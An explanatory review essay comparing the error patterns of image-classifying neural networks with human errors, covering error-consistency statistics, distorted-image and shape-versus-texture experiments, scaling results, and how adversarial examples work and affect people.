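# Why the errors of trained neural networks look alien to people, and whether brain-inspired models err more like humans

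## Error profiles and how to compare them

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. It consists of many simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. It turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "dog". These networks now label images, steer cars, write text and solve puzzles, and on average they often do as well as people or better. Yet they fail on some inputs that people find easy, and in ways that people do not expect. Researchers in psychology, neuroscience and computer science study these failures to learn how the networks reach their answers and to judge when it is safe to rely on them. Some have also built networks that copy features of the brain, partly in the hope that these would make errors more like people's.

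Two models with the same average accuracy can fail on different images. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes, each belonging to one of 16 categories such as airplane, bear or truck. ViT-B/16, an image classifier trained on labelled photographs, and GPT-5.5, a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts images and replies in text, each named 61 silhouettes correctly and 19 wrongly. Ten people had classified the same silhouettes in an earlier experiment, with an average accuracy of 72%. Calculated from the published scores, their accuracy was about 54% on the silhouettes ViT-B/16 got wrong, but only about 31% on those GPT-5.5 got wrong. GPT-5.5 failed mostly where people also struggle, while ViT-B/16's failures included silhouettes that people usually recognise. The sample is small, and the two models' answers were obtained differently.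 GPT-5.5 chose a name from a list, whereas the researchers matched ViT-B/16's internal output to the nearest category average.

A system's error profile is the pattern of which inputs it gets wrong and which wrong answers it gives. The idea assumes that errors are fairly stable. If people erred only through passing inattention, the items they missed would change from one sitting to the next, and there would be no profile to compare. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) offers some evidence that human errors are more stable than that. It compares 142 people with 46 language models (networks that learn to predict the next piece of text) on questions about everyday causes and effects. The people averaged 71% correct. In a replication with a second group, participants who saw the same question twice tended to repeat their mistakes, and some went on to justify them.

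### What end-to-end training rewards

Most current networks acquire their error profiles through end-to-end training, which adjusts all of a network's weights together so that its final output scores well. People don't specify any intermediate steps.

A photograph enters as a grid of numbers. Each unit adds up its inputs, multiplied by the weights on its connections, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. The last layer produces a probability for every category. A formula called the loss then compares those probabilities with the correct label. One common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer, so a network that gave "cow" a probability of 0.2 incurs a loss of 1.61, and one that gave it 0.9 incurs a loss of 0.11. Working backwards through the layers, the procedure calculates how the loss would change if each weight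 rose slightly. It then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in weight)

The cycle repeats over a very large number of images. AlexNet, the network that brought the method to prominence in 2012, learned from 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. As Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, recount, its error rate on new photographs was 16.4%, against 25.8% for the previous year's winner of the same contest, which was not a neural network. (An answer counted as an error if the right label was missing from the system's five best guesses.)

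The weight update does not favour the features a person would use to recognise a cow. Suppose that 95 of every 100 cow photographs in the training set show grass, and that few photographs of other animals do. Weights that respond to green, grassy texture will then lower the loss, so training will strengthen them alongside weights that respond to horns and legs. The network may then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Grass is a shortcut here, meaning a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails elsewhere.

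Some cues that people ignore are reliable and so are not shortcuts. For example, a fine pattern in an animal's coat that is too faint for people to use may still reliably identify the species in new photographs. A network that relies on this pattern will be more accurate than people on sharp images but will fail when a little blur removes the pattern. The same cue explains both the high accuracy and the odd failure, which is one reason the two so often occur together.

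### Kinds of brain-inspired model

The designers of a brain-inspired model deliberately copy its structure, training signal or training experience from brains or human development. Ordinary networks also borrow from the brain, since their units began as simplified models of nerve cells and their weights as simplified models of synapses. Wichmann and Geirhos stress how much these models leave out, including the rich dynamics of real neurons, their intricate wiring and the processing within their branches. Standard and brain-inspired networks therefore differ in degree, and it matters which feature the designers copied.

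Some brain-inspired models copy features of the brain's anatomy. CORnet-S, an object-recognition network, has recurrent connections, which feed signals back through the same circuits instead of passing them forward once. According to *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020), the network's designers tested hundreds of architectures against Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks partly by how well their internal activity predicts the firing of neurons in primates looking at the same images.

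Other designers change the training signal and keep the network's architecture the same. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) describes earlier work that trained a network's internal responses to be more like recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a late stage in the brain's processing of objects. The loss in this kind of training penalises mismatches with the neurons as well as wrong labels.

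Researchers can also make a network's training data more like human experience. Commercial language models are trained on far more text than any person could read, so some researchers train models on BabyLM, a collection with about as much text as a child might encounter.

Memory limits are another human trait that models could copy, and they show how much depends on the choice of measure. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, keep every earlier word in their input available without fading. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) connects this to a difference in errors. People fairly often make a verb agree with the wrong noun, as in "the key to the cabinets are missing", and transformers do so much less often. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and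 nine language models. People could repeat about seven digits in order on average, while every model managed all lengths up to twenty. Telling the models to imitate a forgetful human had little consistent effect. A hard limit helped more. The model wrote notes into a store that held only four entries, a number taken from psychological estimates of human working memory, and then answered from the notes alone.

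That brought the spread of the models' scores closer to the human spread. But the spread, much like accuracy, reflects how often a system fails, and a model can forget as much as a person while forgetting different things. Wang and colleagues found that the models' patterns of forgetting did not always become more human.

The claim that a model is "more human-like" is too vague to test unless it names a measure. Two studies that limited language models' memory for earlier words got opposite results on how well the models predicted human reading. *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like* (2022) reports that deleting distant words from a model's input improved its fit to human reading behaviour, though other factors might explain the gain. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) reports that transformers with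 gradually fading memory for words, trained on the BabyLM text, learned language better than otherwise identical models with perfect memory but predicted people's reading times less accurately.

### Error consistency

The usual measure for comparing which items two systems get wrong is error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues adapted from Cohen's kappa, a 1960 statistic for agreement between two raters. It starts from the share of items on which both systems are right or both are wrong. That raw figure is misleading by itself, because two systems that are each 95% accurate will agree on about 90% of items even if their errors have nothing to do with each other. Kappa removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

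κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two accuracies are p1 and p2, the expected agreement is p1p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2), the chance that two independent observers are both right plus the chance they are both wrong. A kappa of 1 means the observers fail on exactly the same items, 0 means their errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and a negative value means their errors overlap less than expected by chance.

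Suppose two observers classify the same 100 images. One gets 10 wrong and the other gets 20 wrong, including 5 that the first also got wrong.

| | Second observer right | Second observer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First observer right** | 75 | 15 |
| **First observer wrong** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 80 images, 75 that both get right and 5 that both get wrong, so observed agreement is 0.80. Expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. They share five errors, three more than independent observers would share on average.

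The correction for accuracy is incomplete. In this example, the observers could share at most 10 errors, because the first made only 10. Even if all 10 had been among the second observer's 20, kappa would have been about 0.62, the maximum for these error counts. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) examine this cap and its consequences in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. When two observers are equally accurate, a kappa of 0.25 is what would result if the second copied the first on a quarter of the images and answered independently on the rest. When their accuracies differ, kappa reflects both the copying and the difference in accuracy. A model that outperforms people may therefore score as less human simply because it makes fewer mistakes.

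Shared biases towards particular answers also affect kappa. If two networks both overuse the answer "bird", they will be wrong on many of the same images even when they respond to different features. Qian and colleagues simulated pairs of observers who shared a bias towards one category. Kappa changed with the bias, even though the correlation between the evidence behind the two observers' decisions stayed the same. They also attributed much of the very high agreement between networks in earlier work to the rule for converting 1,000 narrow categories, such as individual dog breeds, into 16 broad ones.

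### Wrong in the same way, and the human standard

Error consistency doesn't depend on what the wrong answers were. In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) imagine two systems of nearly equal accuracy, one of which mistakes bears for cats while the other mistakes bears for books. Kappa does not distinguish these errors, but most people would. They compare this to a multiple-choice exam. Two students who miss the same question may just have found it hard, but two who keep choosing the same wrong option probably share a misunderstanding or were both misled by the wording.

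Misclassification agreement measures how often two systems give the same wrong answer on the items they both got wrong, again corrected for chance. The formula has the same form as before, but the expected agreement is calculated from how often each system uses each answer within those shared errors. Suppose two systems are both wrong on 40 images and give the same wrong name on 20 of them. The observed agreement is 0.50. If their preferences for certain names would produce agreement on 8 of the 40 images by chance, the expected agreement is 0.20, and misclassification agreement is (0.50 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or about 0.38.

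Both numbers need to be compared with the agreement between people, because people do not agree perfectly with one another. Researchers therefore compute the same measures for pairs of people on the same items and use the average as the human-human ceiling. In the silhouette experiment, the ten observers formed 45 pairs, whose kappa averaged 0.489 and ranged from 0.150 to 0.812.

The opening example compared each model with the whole human group, so it is fairer to set the models' scores beside each person's kappa with the other nine people. Athreya and Malladi found that those values ranged from 0.313 to 0.616. ViT-B/16, at 0.218, falls below all of them, although its score would be unremarkable for a single pair of people. GPT-5.5, at 0.510, falls inside the range. It is slightly above the ceiling, but the ceiling is an average, so exceeding it does not make a model more human than people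 are.

### When the measures fail

Both measures need a moderate number of errors. If neither system makes any, kappa is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. If only one system is perfect, observed and expected agreement both equal the other's accuracy, so kappa is zero whichever images the other gets wrong. Kappa is also unreliable when accuracy is nearly perfect. When two systems each miss one image in 100, kappa is 1 if they miss the same image and about −0.01 if they miss different ones. Misclassification agreement has even less data to work with because it uses only shared errors. In the worked example above, it would be based on five images.

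Very hard images cause a different problem, because people who cannot see what an image shows can only guess, and their guesses do not match. A model's low kappa on such images might look like evidence of alien errors, even though two people would score just as low. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sorted 65 kinds and degrees of image distortion by how much each reduced human accuracy. In 11 of them, people did no better than chance, or about one correct answer in 16, given the 16 categories. Xu and colleagues left these 11 out when they compared models with people.

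Klein and colleagues advise at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, and no higher than 90%. Even with 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval for kappa is about 0.2 wide. The silhouettes are about as hard as recommended, but there are far too few of them to distinguish models with similar scores.

### From resemblance to cause and safety

For any strange machine error, we can ask whether it is really unlike the errors people make, what causes it, and whether the difference makes the system less safe. Error consistency and misclassification agreement help answer the first question but help only a little with the second. Geirhos and colleagues regard consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for two systems to share a strategy, and they point out that two sorting programs can use different methods and return identical lists. To find a cause, researchers usually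 have to change the training data, the available cues or the network's structure and check whether the errors change too.

Safety also depends on other facts, such as how much harm an error does and who can catch it. Xu and colleagues argued in 2024 that systems whose errors resemble human ones are inherently more trustworthy. That is plausible where people have to anticipate a machine's failures, and the weirdness that Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders see in AI mistakes makes them hard to anticipate. It is much less convincing where a person has to check the machine's work, because a checker who finds the same cases hard as the machine does will tend to miss its errors.

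## Distorted photographs: which images people and networks get wrong

People and networks both name about 96% of ordinary photographs correctly, which leaves few errors to compare. Researchers therefore make the images harder by blurring them, adding noise, lowering the contrast or turning them upside down. People and networks then sort the same altered images into the same 16 categories.

In the usual version of the experiment, a person sees each image for 200 milliseconds. A patch of noise then replaces the image to cut short visual processing, and the person clicks on one of 16 icons, each representing a broad category. Most of the networks learned from ImageNet, the collection of over a million labelled photographs used to train AlexNet, and they produce a probability for each of its 1,000 narrow categories. The researchers average the probabilities of the narrow categories within each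 broad one and take the broad category with the highest average as the network's answer.

### Networks that fail together

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared ten people with 16 convolutional networks, then the standard image classifiers. A convolutional network applies the same small grids of weights at every position in an image, so its early layers respond to local patterns such as edges and patches of fur. They tested both on silhouettes, line drawings and 1,280 composites that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On the composites, kappa averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and the widely used convolutional network ResNet-50. CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections, did no better.

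The networks agreed with one another far more. The highest kappa in the study, 0.793, was between ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which have 18 and 121 layers and quite different wiring. On all three kinds of image, pairs of networks agreed more than pairs of people did. Combining several networks would therefore catch fewer errors than one might hope.

The low kappa between people and networks exaggerates how different their errors are. An answer to a composite counted as correct only if it matched the shape, and people scored about 78% while ResNet-50 scored 18%. Observers so far apart in accuracy cannot have a high kappa. Based on the published accuracies, the highest kappa ResNet-50 could have reached with these people was about 0.12 on the composites and 0.05 on the line drawings. Its kappa of 0.068 on the composites was more than half of that maximum. A better test would compare people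 with networks that are about as accurate as they are on distorted images.

Such networks soon existed. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered images, for which 90 people supplied 85,120 answers. The alterations included blur, random noise, rotation, false colours and a high-pass filter, which keeps fine detail and removes broad areas of light and dark. Some of the models had learned from much larger collections than ImageNet. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, was much more accurate than people overall. So, by a smaller margin, was a vision transformer trained on 14 million. (A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and calculates how each patch relates to all the others.)

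The models' errors had not converged with people's in the same way. On 12 of the 17 sets, where the best models were more accurate than people, kappa with people stayed low and did not rise with a model's accuracy. On the other five (sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, composites and blurred images), people were still more accurate, and kappa rose almost in step with a model's accuracy. Some of that rise is arithmetic, since a smaller difference in accuracy allows a higher kappa. Still, on the sketches, a few models trained on very large collections agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with each other.

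### Children and adults

People might agree with one another because they have all had decades of practice at seeing things in fog, rain and dim light. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) tested this idea in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* with 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. They made the task a game in which each child chose a character, such as a spy or a detective, pointed to the answer on a printed sheet and collected coins and stars. Each image appeared for 300 milliseconds, slightly longer than usual. In one experiment, the researchers made as many as 35% of the pixels black or white at random.

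The youngest children, aged four to six, were less accurate than adults, but mainly in certain categories. They recognised only 36% of undistorted clocks, against 97% for adults, yet were nearly as good as adults at recognising cars and aeroplanes. Noise reduced children's and adults' accuracy by about the same proportion.

Children also tended to fail on the same noisy images as adults. On distorted images, kappa averaged 0.361 between people from different age groups and 0.127 between people and five networks. The networks ranged from VGG-19, an older design much less accurate than people, to one trained on 3.6 billion images that was as accurate as people. Differences in accuracy will again have lowered the kappa between people and networks somewhat. Some samples were also small, with only three adults in each experiment and as few as 20 images shared by some pairs of observers.

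Even so, long practice probably doesn't explain the human pattern. Huber and colleagues estimated that 13- to 15-year-olds have seen about 779 million images, if every movement of the eyes to a new point counts as a new image, which is surely too generous. The network trained on 3.6 billion images processed 7.2 billion, counting repeats, to become about as robust.

### Shortcuts and texture

Surprisingly, networks with very different designs fail on the same images. Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2021 that shortcuts are the reason. Networks trained on the same photographs encounter the same unreliable cues, and any design flexible enough to use them will end up doing so.

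If this explanation is right, changing a network's training images should alter its errors more than changing its design does. A network whose design prevents it from using many cues should also make errors unlike those of more flexible networks. The researchers tested both predictions by measuring kappa between ResNet-50 and four other networks. One was a second ResNet-50, trained on photographs repainted in the styles of various paintings so that texture no longer indicated the category. Another was BagNet-9, which can use only tiny patches of an image.

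| Network compared with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Repainted photographs | Line drawings | Silhouettes | Composites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (different design, same training images) | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50 (same design, repainted training images) | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Small vision transformer (flexible design) | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9 (restricted design) | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

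All ten comparisons are in the predicted direction, although the difference is small for silhouettes in the upper pair of rows and for composites in the lower pair. Differences in accuracy probably explain part of the pattern here too. But these comparisons are stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the training images, kept the design the same and found that the errors changed.

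The composites help identify one of the cues. An image-processing network makes them by covering the outline of, say, a cat with the texture of elephant skin. People nearly always answer "cat", while standard networks more often answer "elephant". Shape bias is the share of answers that follow the shape, among those that follow either the shape or the texture. It averages 96% in adults, is already 88% in four- to six-year-olds, and is 21% in ResNet-50.

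Texture is a reliable cue in ordinary photographs, but relying on it is a shortcut that can fail on sketches and silhouettes, where the texture is missing, and on composites, where it is misleading.

Texture is one cause of the unfamiliar errors, but there must be others. In the 2020 study, training on repainted photographs raised shape bias from 21% to 81%, and kappa with people on the composites rose from 0.068 to 0.195. That test favoured networks that rely on shape, because it counted answers that follow the shape as correct. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) gives results for all 17 image sets. Adding noise to a ResNet-50's images, in both training and testing, raised its shape bias from 21% to 78% but lowered its kappa with people from 0.21 to 0.18 and its accuracy from 56% to 43%. A network can therefore rely mostly on shape and still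 fail on different images from people.

### The ranking of models depends on difficulty

Averages over many distortions mix images that almost everyone recognises with images that hardly anyone can. The settings of different distortions are not comparable either, since a degree of blur and a percentage of noisy pixels have no common unit. In 2026, Xu and colleagues dealt with both problems by measuring every distortion by its effect on people. They first converted each accuracy *a* into a logit, ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)), which spreads out scores that bunch together near 100%. The difficulty of a distortion is then:

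difficulty score = (mean logit on distorted images − mean logit on undistorted images) / standard deviation of the logits on undistorted images

Suppose people average 90% accuracy on undistorted images, a logit of 2.20, with a standard deviation of 0.30. If a certain amount of blur reduces their accuracy to 50%, a logit of 0, the score for that blur is (0 − 2.20) / 0.30, or about −7.3. More negative scores mean harder images.

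Xu and colleagues used a clustering method to sort the scores into four groups, which they call regimes. In the reference regime, people do about as well as on undistorted images. In the near regime they lose a moderate amount of accuracy, and in the far regime they lose much more. In the extreme regime they can only guess. The far regime is the least sharply defined, because few distortions fell in it.

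The regimes correspond to real differences in how people err. People's mistakes were more alike across different distortions of similar difficulty than across different strengths of the same distortion. In the near regime, people largely missed the same images and often gave them the same wrong name. Xu and colleagues suggest that a mild distortion can make one object look like a particular other object to most people. In the far regime, errors varied more from person to person. Very low contrast was an exception, because people agreed strongly on which images they could not recognise, though their wrong answers were scattered.

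Xu and colleagues then tested 31 models from three families: convolutional networks, vision transformers, and vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from images paired with text. For each model, they averaged two measures of its agreement with people, error consistency and misclassification agreement, and divided the result by the same average for pairs of people. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model agrees with people as much as people agree with one another.

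| Regime | Closer to human errors | Further from human errors |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Vision-language models, convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
| Far | Vision-language models, vision transformers | Convolutional networks |

The switch in ranking fits what is known about texture. Mild distortions leave much of the texture intact, so a network that relies on it can still give the answers people give. People may also use texture themselves when the shape becomes a little unclear. Heavy blur or noise destroys fine texture, and there the kappa between convolutional networks and people fell almost to zero. Vision transformers depend less on texture, which may be why they do better under heavy distortion. It is harder to explain why they did poorly in the near regime, since they were often the most accurate models on clear images.

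These rankings do not isolate the effect of design. Most of the convolutional networks and transformers had learned only from ImageNet, the vision-language models from much larger collections of images with text. Xu and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the difference between families comes from training. They also counted EfficientNet, usually regarded as a convolutional network, among the transformers.

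In neither regime did any of the 31 models agree with people nearly as much as people agree with each other. GPT-5.5 fell within the human range on 80 silhouettes, but silhouettes are one of the five kinds of image on which agreement had already been rising with accuracy. Xu and colleagues did not test general-purpose models like GPT-5.5, so it remains open whether such models would also match people on noisy or low-contrast photographs.

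### Whether scale closes the gap

Larger training collections have clearly improved accuracy, but their effect on errors is less straightforward. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images, and in 2021 it had one of the highest kappas with people of any model tested. Geirhos and colleagues tried to find out why. The amount of data was probably not the reason, because Noisy Student had learned from a similar number of images and had a low kappa. Better labels did not seem to be the reason either, because a ResNet-50 became no more robust when it was trained on labels that CLIP had generated for all of ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's own method did badly on distorted images. The advantage appeared only when that method was combined with a vision transformer.

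Jaini and colleagues found a larger gain with generative classifiers, which are image generators used as classifiers. Imagen, a Google model that generates images from written descriptions, was trained to remove noise from images. To classify a photograph, the researchers added noise to it and had the model clean it up once for every category, with a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog". They repeated this at many noise levels and chose the category whose cleaned-up versions were closest, on a weighted average, to the original photograph. Stable Diffusion works in a similar way. Parti, another image generator, builds its images piece by piece and can directly calculate how probable a photograph is under each description.

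The table gives results over the 17 image sets, except for shape bias, which comes from the composites. ViT-22B is a very large vision transformer trained on 4 billion images.

| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| CLIP | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
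| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |

Imagen had the highest kappa of any model up to that time, although Jaini and colleagues say that a substantial gap to human agreement remained. Scale does not explain its lead over ViT-22B, which is larger and learned from more images. Learning to generate images may have helped, but the models also differ in their training data, image resolution and the way they process text, so the comparison cannot show whether it did. Imagen and the other two generators were also much worse than people at recognising rotated objects, and all three had trouble drawing an upside-down dog on request.

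A more accurate network can agree less with people. Of three versions of ViT-22B, the most accurate scored 84% and had a kappa with people of 0.20, while the least accurate scored 64% and had a kappa of 0.28. Unequal accuracy may account for part of the difference in kappa.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report a similar reversal on three measures that do not involve counting errors. One is how well a network's internal activity predicts the firing of neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex. Among the best models at each level of ImageNet accuracy, the predictions improved until accuracy reached about 70%, when they accounted for roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and then worsened.

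A second set of neural recordings, made while monkeys looked at different parts of the same picture, showed the same pattern across hundreds of networks. EVA-02, a 2023 network with better-than-human accuracy, predicted these neurons' responses no better than a small network from 2019.

The third measure compares the parts of an image that people and networks use to recognize an object. In an online game called ClickMe, people highlighted the regions that they thought identified an object. For each network, the researchers calculated which pixels most influenced its decision. The match between the human and network maps rose with accuracy at first, then dropped steeply as the networks came to depend more on backgrounds and even watermarks, which can turn into shortcuts.

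Wichmann and Geirhos argue that maps of influential pixels do not adequately explain what a network has learned, which weakens the ClickMe result. The neural recordings don't have this problem, but a network can resemble a monkey's neurons less and still miss many of the same images as people. The two lines of evidence are therefore compatible. Larger and differently trained models now share more errors with people on some kinds of image, while the most accurate ones increasingly reach their answers differently from people.

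Networks seem able to become more accurate without this decline. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the regions that people had highlighted, the networks' decisions became more like people's, and their activity predicted the monkey neurons better. What training rewards seems to matter more than the amount of training.

### Whether the comparison is fair

The psychologist Chaz Firestone has objected that unequal test conditions can create apparent differences between people and machines. Either may have an ability and still fail a test that suits the other better. A difference in scores may then reflect the test more than how either recognises objects.

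*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes one such case, in which researchers cropped or coarsened photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. The last small step, from a recognisable image to an unrecognisable one, cut human accuracy by 71 percentage points but the accuracy of computer vision systems by only 14. The researchers concluded that human vision uses features that the machines lacked. However, they had chosen the images by finding where people failed. When a later study used a network to choose the images, the network's accuracy dropped by a fairly large amount and people's by a small one.

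The experiments with distorted photographs avoid several of these problems. People and networks classify the same images and choose from the same 16 categories. In the 2021 study, the images were also the same size for both, and people first did 320 practice trials. The short viewing time and the patch of noise are meant to make people's situation much like that of a network that processes each image once.

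People and models still did not take these tests under equal conditions. Huber and colleagues used only photographs that at least two adults had already recognised in earlier experiments, which favours people on accuracy. Jaini and colleagues had to shrink the images to 64 by 64 pixels for Imagen, while people had seen them at 224 by 224. But Imagen could process each image many times, while people saw each one for a fifth of a second. Such differences can affect which images a system misses as well as how many. The human-human ceiling does not reflect them, because the people in each pair took the test under the same conditions. Part of the gap between a model and the ceiling may therefore come from differences in how people and models were tested.

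The experiments also gave people only a glance at each image, so the results cover only the errors people make at a glance. With more time, people would probably recognise some of the images they missed, and the remaining errors might be different. A radiologist studying a scan or a driver watching a distant shape on the road can look again, and these experiments do not measure which errors people still make after a second look.

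## Images designed to make a network and a person disagree

Blur and noise make images harder for both people and networks to recognize. Researchers can also use a network to search for images it will get wrong, and these failures look much stranger than the ones on distorted photographs. A network may label a panda as a gibbon after a change too faint for people to see. It may also respond to static exactly as it does to a photograph of a bear.

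### How tiny changes add up

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) produced the best-known one by changing the pixels of a panda photograph by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The network classified the original photograph as a panda and the altered one as a gibbon.

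Their explanation starts with a single unit that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that an attacker may change each value by at most a small amount, ε. The most effective attack raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one. All the changes then push the total in the same direction:

change in total = ε × m × n

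Here m is the average size of the weights, ignoring their signs, and n is the number of values.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, each scaled here from 0 to 1. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker changes each value by 1/255, one step on an image file's scale, in whichever direction raises the total. The total rises by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the unit detects cats and its total was −3, the new total is 2.9. The usual formula for turning the total into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−total), gives a 5% chance of a cat before the change and a 95% chance after it. In an image with only 100 values, the same attack would raise the total by just 0.004. Even in the large image, random changes of the same size would typically shift the total by only about 0.015, because they mostly cancel out.

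Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a deep network, though more complicated than one sum, behaves much like one, because designers favour nearly linear units, which are easier to train. This suggested a quick attack, the fast gradient sign method. It uses the same backward calculation as training, but keeps the weights fixed and works out how the loss would change if each pixel value rose slightly. It then shifts every value by ε in the direction that increases the loss. With ε set to a quarter of the range from black to white, the attack raised a simple linear classifier's error rate on handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%, although people can still read the altered digits easily.

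Near-linearity cannot be the whole explanation. Many networks follow one linear formula within a small region of the space of possible images and a different formula in the next region. If the argument held strictly, a photograph and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different ones, and that networks are less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random direction. Small changes can still add up in a network that is only roughly linear, but this does not explain why the weights give so much influence to patterns people do not notice.

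### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

One possibility is that these patterns help the network to classify ordinary photographs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made this idea precise. A feature, in their terms, is any number that a program can calculate from an image, such as a score for how furry it looks. For a task with two categories, they code the label y as +1 or −1 and scale each feature f so that its average is zero. They then apply two tests:

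- useful: the average of y × f(x) is above zero
- robust: the average is still above zero after an attacker makes the most damaging small change to each image x

A non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second. It helps with ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it.

To find out whether networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered a photograph of, for example, a dog until a trained network classified it as a cat. They labelled the altered photograph "cat", although it still looked like a dog to a person. They did this for a whole training set, choosing the new labels at random, and trained a new network on the altered photographs and their new labels. They then tested the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

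The second network correctly classified 63.3% of the test photographs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, where guessing would give 10%. It would have learned nothing useful if the alterations had exploited meaningless quirks of the first network.

In a second, harder version of the experiment, the researchers replaced labels by a fixed rule, for example by relabeling every dog as "cat". A dog's visible shape then predicted the label "cat" throughout the training set, so a network that relied on shape would get ordinary dogs wrong. Accuracy fell but stayed far above chance.

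| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The training labels looked wrong to people, so the second network must have learned from patterns that people do not see. Those patterns must also have occurred in ordinary photographs, because otherwise they would not have helped with the test. Like the faint coat pattern described earlier, they are reliable cues as long as nothing alters them.

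The same idea helps to explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered photographs and found that the first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those photographs. An attacker can therefore develop an image on their own network and use it against one they cannot inspect.

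Researchers disagree about how alien these patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the patterns are, arguing that a network should be able to learn good general-purpose descriptions of images from any truly useful features.

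Non-robust features do not account for every adversarial example, either. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights.

### How far people share the sensitivity

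If some of these patterns are fragments of things people recognise, people might respond to them a little. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They designed each image to fool ten networks, since an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. They also blurred the networks' input towards the edges, as the eye does. They changed pixel values by up to 32 out of 255, which people could see, but people who had time to look still recognised a cat as a cat.

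Thirty-eight people saw the images for 63 or 71 milliseconds, about a third of the usual time in the experiments with distorted photographs, and chose between two categories such as cat and dog. They made more errors on the altered images than on the original photographs or on photographs to which the researchers had added the same pattern upside down. The second comparison suggests that a general loss of image quality was not the only cause. In another condition, neither answer was right, so people might have to call an aeroplane altered towards "dog" either a cat or a dog. They chose the category favoured by the alteration more often than chance would predict.

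Elsayed and colleagues thought that people with unlimited time were not fooled. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, looked for a weaker influence with a more sensitive test. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit. For example, they might alter one version of a photograph of an omelette towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", then ask which looked more like a cat. Both versions obviously show an omelette, which doesn't help people choose between them, so even a faint influence from the alterations could affect their answers.

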